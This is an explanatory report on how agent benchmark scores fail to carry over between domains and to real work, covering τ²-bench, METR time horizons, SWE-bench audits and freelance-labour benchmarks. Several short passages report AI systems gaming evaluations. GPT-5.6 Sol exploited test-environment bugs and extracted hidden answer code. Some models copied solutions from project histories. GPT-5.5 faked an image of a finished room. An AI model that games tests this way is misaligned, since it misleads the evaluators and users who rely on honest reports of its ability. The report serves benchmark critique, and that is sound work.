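| Part of τ²-bench | Rufus-Air | Nemotron-3-Super | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 76.0% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 70.5% |
| Retail | 84.6% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 73.7% |
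| Telecom | 75.4% | 57.5% | 25.7% | 28.9% |

The models rank almost the same in telecom, where only the bottom two change places, but their scores do not carry over. GLM-4.5-Air is within two points of Rufus-Air on airline tasks and 50 points behind in telecom, so a company that had tested both only on airline bookings would have had no warning of the telecom gap. These models are weaker than the current flagships, which average between 86% and 91% on τ²-bench in the results from Wu and colleagues and may vary less between parts of the benchmark.

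Small differences in the airline row mean little. *Divergent Paths* (2026) lists 50 official tasks for airline and 114 each for retail and telecom. With a 75% success rate on 50 tasks, the standard error of the estimated success rate on airline requests in general could be as high as six percentage points, because repeating the same tasks doesn't enlarge the sample of tasks. The drop in telecom is far too large to be due to chance.

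A score can also depend on which model simulates the customer. GLM-4.5-Air's retail score rose from 57.0% to 80.7% when Claude Sonnet 5 simulated the customer instead of Claude Sonnet 4. *Rufus-Air* reports that all four models scored highest with Sonnet 5 in retail, airline and telecom. The ranking in telecom was the same with every simulated customer, but in airline the top model was sometimes Rufus-Air and sometimes Nemotron-3-Super. Two published retail scores may therefore differ by 20 points only because different models simulated the customer.

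Equal scores in two domains don't necessarily represent equal achievement. In some τ-bench tasks, the right response is to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the original airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones. GPT-4o's 2024 scores were 35% on airline tasks, slightly below the do-nothing agent, and 61% on retail tasks, far above it. The latest release of τ²-bench contains more than 75 corrections to airline and retail tasks, so its scores are not comparable with those from 2024.

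The refund shop can work out the same minimum for its own tests. If 15% of its test requests should be refused, an agent that never pays anyone would score up to 15%.

### A competition with hidden tasks

An agent's ranking could change even between two sets of tasks from the same domain. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, using an industrial maintenance competition with 149 registered teams. Agents had to answer questions such as which faults a cooling unit's sensors could detect, or which repair jobs could be combined into one maintenance visit.

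Every team used the same model, Llama 3 70B. Teams in the planning track could change only the prompts and code that produced the agent's plan, while those in the execution track could change only how the agent carried the plan out. A public leaderboard showed how each submission did on 11 scenarios. The organisers then scored each team's best public submission on 11 hidden scenarios.

The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 for the 20 planning entries and −0.13 for the 13 execution entries. In execution, one team's score fell from 72.7% in the public evaluation to 45.5% in the hidden one, and two other teams' scores rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance.

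Thirteen entries are too few to support that conclusion. A 95% interval for the execution correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the data are consistent with anything from a fairly strong negative relation to a moderate positive one. The scores were also coarse, since each scenario was worth 9.1 points and the 13 entries had only five different public scores.

Chance alone could explain the result. An agent with a 55% chance on each of 11 scenarios has a standard error of 15 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 21 points, so a fall of 27 isn't unusual. Suppose the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points and carried over perfectly to the hidden scenarios. The expected correlation would still be only

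$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+15^2}\approx 0.31$$

and an estimate from 13 teams could easily come out below zero. The shared model makes a small spread likely, since the teams differed only in their prompts or workflow code. For the same reason, the competition can't show how well rankings of different models carry over.

The hidden scenarios were not very different from the public ones either. The full list shows that they are mostly reworded requests about the same cooling units, although the main text describes them as coming from unseen kinds of equipment. For example, one public scenario is a request for a machine's events in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart is a request for events in the first week of June.

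The planning result is more informative. Public scores predicted hidden ones with a correlation of 0.69, though an appendix gives 0.62, apparently for only the 11 teams ranked in both tracks. The average planning score fell by 11.3 points on the hidden scenarios. Some fall is likely whenever organisers pick each team's best result from many attempts, because the best score usually reflects luck as well as skill. A shop that tries 30 versions of a prompt on the same test requests and keeps the best one can also expect a lower success rate the following month.

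Even the final ranking depended heavily on arbitrary scoring choices. When Patel and colleagues recalculated the results with 80 other combinations of weights and scales, the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

### Ranking agents by predictive validity

The same lead author's group used the competition as evidence for a new way of ranking agents. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that a leaderboard should be valued for its predictive validity, which means how well results on a test forecast results on the tasks one cares about. They measure it as the correlation between agents' ranks on the test and their ranks on tasks outside it, and propose three tests of increasing difficulty:

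- **Held-out scenarios.** Split a benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of task types in both parts, and compare the rankings. Passing this test proves little, but failing it is serious.
- **Another type of task.** Rank the agents on all types but one and see whether the ranking holds on the type left out, then repeat for each type. A maintenance company would learn whether a ranking on cooling units also holds for hydraulic pumps.
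- **Altered requests.** Reword each request, rename the equipment, express dates differently or add irrelevant details, without changing the right answer.

The refund shop could run all three. It could first divide last month's requests at random. It could then rank agents on plain returns and damaged items, and check whether the ranking holds for split payments. Finally, it could rewrite the requests in other customers' words.

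A correlation describes a test and a whole group of agents, so it can't serve as one agent's score. Patel and colleagues therefore suggest scoring each agent with

$$PV = \alpha\,\bar Y - \beta\,\sigma - \gamma\,\text{IQR}$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the agent's average score on the benchmark, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rank across the three tests. IQR is the interquartile range, the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its scores on individual scenarios. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are not yet set.

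The last term behaves oddly when scenarios are scored only as pass or fail. An agent that passes 80% of them has an IQR of 0, because more than three quarters of its scores are 1. An agent that passes 70% has an IQR of 1, and one that passes 20% has an IQR of 0. A small change in success rate could therefore cause a large change in the final score.

The group also states in advance what would count against its position. It promises to publish the position as refuted if a controlled experiment doesn't show all of the following:

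1. The rank correlation between the benchmark and the outside tasks is below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests.
2. In at least 10% of random splits, agents from the top three drop out of the top five.
3. Agents with higher average scores tend to vary more outside the benchmark, with a correlation above 0.2.
4. The top ten by the new score and the top ten by average score have an overlap below 0.85, where overlap means the number of agents in both lists divided by the number in either.

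Stating such conditions is unusual and welcome in a position paper, but some of them are too easy to meet. If the two top tens differ by a single agent, nine agents are in both lists and 11 are in at least one, so the overlap is 0.82 and the fourth condition is met. Random error can satisfy the first condition even if the true ranking carries over perfectly, as the calculation for the 11-scenario competition shows. A fairer test would compare the correlation between the original and new types of task with the correlation between two random halves of the same type, which is subject to the same random error.

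The evidence for the position is thin so far. The competition's figure of −0.13 comes from one test with mostly reworded scenarios, and Patel and colleagues accept that it is only suggestive. The interval around the planning correlation of 0.69 extends to their own threshold of 0.85. They also cite rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between the benchmarks in *General Agent Evaluation* and quote that study as finding a lack of robust generalisation. But the abstracts of both versions give no such correlations and stress that general agents did adapt to new domains.

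Another example comes from PHMForge, a benchmark for predicting machine failures. The pass rate was 84.1% on bearings but only 42.7% on motors, although the tasks had the same format. The high pass rate on bearings didn't carry over to motors, but these figures don't show whether an agent that beat another on bearings would also beat it on motors.

Patel and colleagues have not run the experiment they describe. All their evidence comes from industrial maintenance, much of it from unpublished student projects and technical reports. They also have no data linking an agent's ranking to its performance after a company starts using it, such as how often staff overrule it or how many false alarms it raises. Their three tests all compare one set of benchmark tasks with another, so an agent could keep its rank on every test and still do badly with real customers.

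## Comparing domains by the length of task an agent can complete

Rankings don't show how demanding a job the best agent can handle, and neither do percentage scores, because 60% on a hard benchmark may be a greater achievement than 90% on an easy one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person, a scale that could in principle apply to any kind of work. Most of them worked at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

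An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. An agent with a horizon of 100 minutes should complete about half of the tasks that take a professional 100 minutes, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent spends on them, since the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

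### How METR estimates a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, according to METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

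METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ is the slope. When $t$ equals $h$, the right side is zero and $p$ is 50%. Doubling the task's length divides the odds of success by $e^b$, which is about 1.8 at METR's average slope of 0.6. An agent with that slope and a 100-minute horizon succeeds on 77% of 25-minute tasks, 65% of 50-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

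A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. At least two thirds of the variance in its results therefore came from differences between tasks, much as it did for the coding agents that other researchers ran repeatedly.

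The curve can also fit the data badly. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

The choice of tasks also matters. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and random noise, with a smaller contribution from its new testing software. If a model's horizon can change this much between two suites from the same domain, comparisons between domains can only be rough.

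### Horizons outside software

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same formula to nine existing benchmarks, mostly using published scores. In programming, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of the time had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where an agent operates a desktop or website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

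Computer use was improving at a similar rate, though. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, computer use was about two years behind software. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

The level of success clearly did not carry over from software to computer use. Suppose a refund takes a shop's staff four minutes. An agent with a 100-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 would settle about 94% of such requests. If it had to click through an old stock program, where its horizon was only two minutes, it would settle about 35%. The analysis can't show whether rankings of agents carry over, because METR fitted each trend to the best results at each date, which could come from different models and scaffolds.

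These comparisons depend on how long tasks take people, which METR often had to estimate. For LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, METR's Thomas Kwa assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long similar ones had taken him when he prepared for job interviews. For a mathematics benchmark, he timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, METR divided the length of recorded demonstrations by people's 72% success rate.

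METR also guessed the slope in some domains. Where a benchmark published only one overall score per model, METR couldn't work out both the horizon and the slope, so it assumed a slope of 0.6. Suppose an agent scores 20% on a benchmark where every task takes a person ten minutes. A slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of two minutes, but a slope of 0.3 gives 24 seconds and a slope of 1.2 gives four and a half minutes. The assumption matters less when the score is close to 50%, because the horizon is close to the typical task length whatever the slope.

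METR checked this shortcut on its own software tasks, where it knew the slopes. The horizons were usually within 25% of those from the full method and always within a factor of two. That error is small compared with a 40-fold gap, so the conclusion that computer use was far behind seems safe, though the exact ratio is uncertain. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6 and high scores produced horizons that were much too long.

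The choice of domains is harder to correct for. Benchmarks tend to cover work that is cheap to run and score, which also makes it easier to train models on. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out.

### Work where length says little about difficulty

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for the agent. METR treated the relation between length and difficulty on a benchmark as too weak when most models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%.

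For questions about videos, the length of the video predicted success only weakly. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is not a useful measure of the model's ability. METR wondered whether long stretches of irrelevant video were hiding a stronger relation, so it ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which someone had marked the relevant segments. Doubling the length of those segments lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero.

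METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't require more steps. When every step in a task must go right, each additional step is another chance to fail. A question about a film may depend on two scenes whether the film lasts ten minutes or two hours.

Extra length probably makes some refunds harder to get right, but not others. An order with ten returned items takes longer than an order with one, and every item is another chance to pay the wrong amount. A long, angry message also takes staff longer to read, but the refund itself may be simple. A split payment can be difficult even if it takes hardly any extra time.

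Sometimes a task's length fails to predict its difficulty for no obvious reason. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to price. METR found this surprising because the jobs resemble the tasks in its own suite.

### Whether computer use has caught up

Computer-use scores have risen a lot since the 2025 analysis. In the repeated OSWorld runs by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 70.2% of the time with the original instructions. If all OSWorld tasks were equally long and the slope were 0.6, its horizon would be 2.7 times the length of a task. Most OSWorld tasks take a person a few minutes or less, so the horizon would still be measured in minutes.

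Software horizons have grown too. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, another model from early 2026. This comparison gives no sign that the gap has closed, but it is too rough to show how large the gap is now. Some OSWorld instructions are ambiguous, which lowers scores, and a benchmark of short tasks can't measure a long horizon well.

Physical work may be further behind. A later note for METR on the method's limits, by one of the original paper's main authors, puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

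Success also varies widely within what most people would call one domain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed the company's own research tasks in 2026. In October, the estimated success rate was 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That drop corresponds to a slope of about 0.46, and the lower rates from March (23% and 13%) give about 0.69, so METR's 0.6 looks reasonable for this kind of work. But agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. At a slope of 0.6, a gap that large would require a 16-fold difference in task length. Unless the monitoring tasks were far shorter, the kind of work also mattered a great deal.

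### What a 50% horizon implies for dependable work

A shop can't use an agent that fails on half its refunds, so it needs to know how short a task must be for the agent to succeed nearly every time. That length depends on the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length, in the range where success rates are high.

The logistic curve is one possibility. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that if a task is a series of steps that must all succeed, the curve should be exponential instead. In his model the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work (measured in human time), so

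$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

If the failure rate is constant, an agent with a 100-minute horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 100-minute task and a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. METR applied the same assumption to Tesla's cars. If drivers have to take over once an hour on average, the 50% horizon is 60 × ln 2, or about 42 minutes.

Ord's model assumes that an agent fails at the same rate on every task, but GPT-5's results show that failure rates can differ greatly between tasks of similar length. If the rate is instead constant within each task but varies between tasks, following an exponential distribution, the average success rate is $1/(1+t/h)$. This is METR's logistic formula with a slope of ln 2, or 0.69. METR's average slope of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a constant failure rate within each task, as long as the rate is much higher for some tasks than for others.

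The table shows the longest task an agent with a 100-minute horizon could do at each success rate.

| Success rate | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Constant rate, varying between tasks | Same constant rate for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 90% | 8 minutes | 11 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 61 seconds | 87 seconds |
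| 99.9% | 2 seconds | 6 seconds | 9 seconds |

On any of these curves, tasks an agent can complete half the time are at least 69 times as long as tasks it can complete 99% of the time. But for 1,000 refund requests of four minutes each, the logistic curve gives about 58 failures and Ord's model about 27. To get down to 10 failures, the agent would need a horizon of about 13.5 hours on the logistic curve and about 4.6 hours on Ord's model.

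The horizons would have to be for refunds, and nobody could infer those from software results. Even with them, the formula leaves out causes of failure other than task length, such as unclear rules.

### Why the data can't settle the high end

METR reports 80% horizons alongside the 50% ones, but both come from the same two-parameter logistic curve, so they are not separate measurements. The note by the paper's author describes how a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a flatter fitted curve, and therefore a lower 80% horizon, even though it has not become worse at anything. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends look alike, but that similarity is weaker evidence when the same fit determines both.

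METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. The author estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, more than the 228 in METR's whole suite. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

The logistic curve and Ord's model are hard to tell apart using one-minute tasks. An agent with a 100-minute horizon should fail 1.8% of these tasks according to the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, and 0.7% according to Ord's model. With 300 tasks, that means five or six failures versus two, so three or four failures would fit either model. Three faulty tasks could also account for the difference.

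The curves differ much more on long tasks. For 400-minute tasks, the logistic curve gives a 23% success rate and Ord's model gives 6%, a gap that testing on a moderate number of tasks could detect. But an agent's success rate on tasks that long doesn't show how often it makes a mistake in a one-minute task, and the short tasks are the ones a shop would want to hand over.

### METR's own cautions

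METR warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do whatever a professional does in two hours. The people METR times are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, and someone who already knows the project would often be faster. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike much real work.

The paper adds that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon for actual research work at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, far below what the benchmarks suggest.

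Each estimate is very uncertain. In the January 2026 figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The author sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

That interval treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, found that including uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth of horizons over time is therefore better established than any single agent's horizon, which is what a buyer mostly needs to know.

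### The latest measurements

METR's original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With the larger suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. The best models have since neared the limit of what the suite can measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long and puts the model's horizon at at least 16 hours.

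Cheating then made one measurement nearly useless. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and in one case extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The Decoder reports a horizon between 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating runs.

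METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five demanding tasks, including training a small language model quickly and judging conceptual arguments. It published its latest measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

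## The gap between a benchmark and real work in the same domain

An agent's success rate can also fall without a change of domain. The refund agent might score 90% on a public customer-service benchmark but settle only 70% of the shop's requests. In that case, the benchmark may not have measured what the shop thought it did.

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality, or "construct", that its users say it measures, such as skill at repairing software. Predictive validity, which the maintenance researchers proposed for judging leaderboards, requires only that test scores forecast performance. A spelling test might correctly predict which staff will be good at refunds, because careful people do well at both, but it would still measure spelling rather than skill at refunds.

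Five problems can separate a benchmark score from success at real work:

| Problem | Example from refunds | Benchmark score is |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative tasks | The test has no split payments | Too high or too low |
| Scoring that omits something users need | The test checks the payment but not whether the customer could follow the reply | Too high |
| Faulty scoring | The answer key rejects a refund that the policy allows | Too low, or too high if the fault lets errors through |
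| Exposure to the test in training | The model has already seen the test requests and their answers | Too high |
| Missing knowledge of local rules | Nobody told the agent about this shop's $200 limit | Too high |

The shop can solve the last problem by adding the limit to the agent's instructions. It can't change what a model saw in training, so it can only test the model on new requests.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

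Software is the best-studied case because public projects record both their automatic tests and people's decisions about code changes. SWE-bench Verified uses only the tests. In a real project, a maintainer, who is responsible for the code, also reads each change and decides whether to merge it into the program.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 changes written by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they weren't told which changes came from a model.

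The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the code is bad. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rate by 0.68. The adjusted rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. If $S$ is the average benchmark score and $M$ the share of tasks on which maintainers would merge the agent's change, then

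$$S-M=34.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad S-\frac{M}{0.68}=24.2$$

which gives an $S$ of about 58% and an $M$ of about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the passing changes even after the adjustment, though these averages put it nearer 40%.

Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the program or failed to fix the fault. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models', a difference that a pass rate doesn't show. An agent may ignore conventions because it doesn't know them. If a change breaks other code and still passes the tests, the tests were incomplete.

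METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor normally revises a change after a maintainer comments on it, and better instructions might prevent many of the rejections. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

An earlier and much smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found a larger gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and its code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of its changes in detail, including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a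 passing change, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task.

Only four changes passed the tests, so the true share of passing changes that are mergeable could be as high as about half. The two METR results are therefore compatible, especially since the staff in 2025 counted missing tests as a failure and the maintainers in 2026 did not. Changes that failed the tests had problems with documentation and formatting about as often as changes that passed. In this small sample, passing the tests was evidence that the code worked, but little evidence that it had the other qualities a maintainer wants.

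### Faulty tests and remembered answers

A benchmark's tests can also be wrong about whether code works, much as some of τ-bench's answer keys were wrong about flights. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

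The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that requires one particular way of writing the solution. One test loads a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. For example, the tests for one task cover three faults, but its description mentions only one, in a mathematical function.

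OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it examined, or 59.4%. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that a strong model often failed. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and some of the other 362 may also be flawed.

Flaws like these should have limited scores, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting called "edit_only" that the task description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the web framework involved, had added this setting around version 4.1. The model had evidently learned about the later release in training and used that information to predict what the hidden tests would check.

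OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This proves that the models had seen parts of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. The Decoder raises the possibility that OpenAI had a strategic motive, since retiring a contaminated benchmark could hurt rivals who score well on it. However, OpenAI's own model was also affected, and the company published the prompts and replies for several examples.

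Flawed tasks can lower a model's benchmark score while its memory of the answers raises it, so the final score looks plausible. That score partly measures how well the model remembers the project's history instead of how well it can repair the project.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because of its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with investigating agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

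The engineers labelled 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks as broken because their tests are too lax, so an incomplete repair passes. If every broken task had rejected all correct solutions, no agent could have scored above about 73%, even by the lower count of broken tasks. The best agents scored higher, so they must have passed some broken tasks through lax tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The comparison of five current models in bad-advice tests used both software benchmarks, so a lead of a few points there may not reflect any difference in skill at software repair.

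### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

Even a flawless software repair test would measure only software repair, but people often use agent benchmarks to judge how much work agents can do in general. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, by Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford (2026), examines how well benchmark tasks represent that work. It compares 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the activities each involves.

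They sampled about 10,000 of the tasks, stopping within each large benchmark once further tasks added little variety. GPT-5 matched each sampled task to every relevant entry in a list of work domains and a list of skills. Coverage, the share of entries with at least one matching task, was 56.5% for domains and 85.4% for skills.

Coverage is a lenient measure because a single task is enough to cover an entry, so the distribution of tasks is more informative. Most tasks fall under computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Among skills, the benchmarks concentrate on finding information and working with computers, and have very little on interacting with other people, which a refund agent does all day.

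These results depend on GPT-5's matching. The researchers checked 90 tasks by hand, and two people and the model agreed about 90% of the time. Errors at that rate couldn't create the large imbalance towards computing. The smallest shares are less certain. If legal tasks really make up 0.3% of the total, a random sample of 90 would probably include none, so the check can't show how often GPT-5 misses them.

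Wang and colleagues add that a task can be relevant to a job without being typical of it. A benchmark question about a tax form counts as accounting, but an accountant may spend most of the day tracking down missing receipts. Only 8.5% of the sampled tasks drew on more than three domains of work.

### Professional documents and complete freelance projects

Two benchmarks were designed to be closer to paid work, and their scores are very far apart. In OpenAI's GDPval, the task is to produce the kind of document a professional might finish in a day, such as a price quotation or a report on an insurance claim. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 complete projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two and is the source of most of the details below.

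| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them | Real projects from the freelance site Upwork |
| Typical result | Text, spreadsheets and other office files | 3D models, animation, design, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the agent's work to a professional's, or calls it a tie | Evaluators rate the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's |
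| Best score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The second score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder and the newsletter Import AI (2026) report 16.1% for Fable 5, which differs from the second score by less than one project.

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at a very high reasoning setting but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so a difference in models doesn't explain the gap.

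Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. The projects' greater length may therefore not explain the gap, although Brand and Burnham mention it as one factor. The median project length is also only about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI, and a few very long projects raise the average to 29 hours.

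The type of output probably matters more. The organisers chose projects whose results a person could judge by looking or listening, which favoured visual and audio work. An agent can write a report using only text and code, but redesigning an engagement ring requires a 3D model and realistic pictures. Agents have long been weaker at operating graphical programs than at writing code. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and then used an image generator to fake a convincing picture of the finished room.

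A freelance project may also have several parts that all need to be usable. One client wanted a 3D model of some earbuds and five animations of their features. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of producing a usable version of each of the six parts, it would deliver a complete set only 26% of the time.

GDPval is a reasonable test of drafting documents from clear instructions. The Remote Labor Index has good construct validity for self-contained multimedia commissions, since real clients paid for its projects. But an agent that scores 74% on GDPval cannot do 74% of the work that makes up GDP, and Brand and Burnham point out that remote labour includes far more than the index covers.

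Both benchmarks also supply all the information a task needs and leave out company policies and processes. This is realistic for a freelancer with a written brief, but an employee often has to know, for example, that one customer always gets extra time to pay, or that the finance department rejects a certain form. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that an agent could find out and follow the refund shop's rules.

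The choice of judge can change a score as much as the choice of model. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an LLM judge that opened each piece of work in the proper software and compared it with the freelancer's. The Center adjusted the judge until it agreed with human evaluators on four earlier systems, then tried it on two new models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.33%. Its success rates for the new models were more than double the human ones, but it still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

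### Research questions without a fixed answer

In benchmarks of AI research, an agent usually has to improve a known number, such as a model's training speed, because a program can score the result. Research also involves choosing what to investigate and deciding what the evidence proves, which are harder to score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

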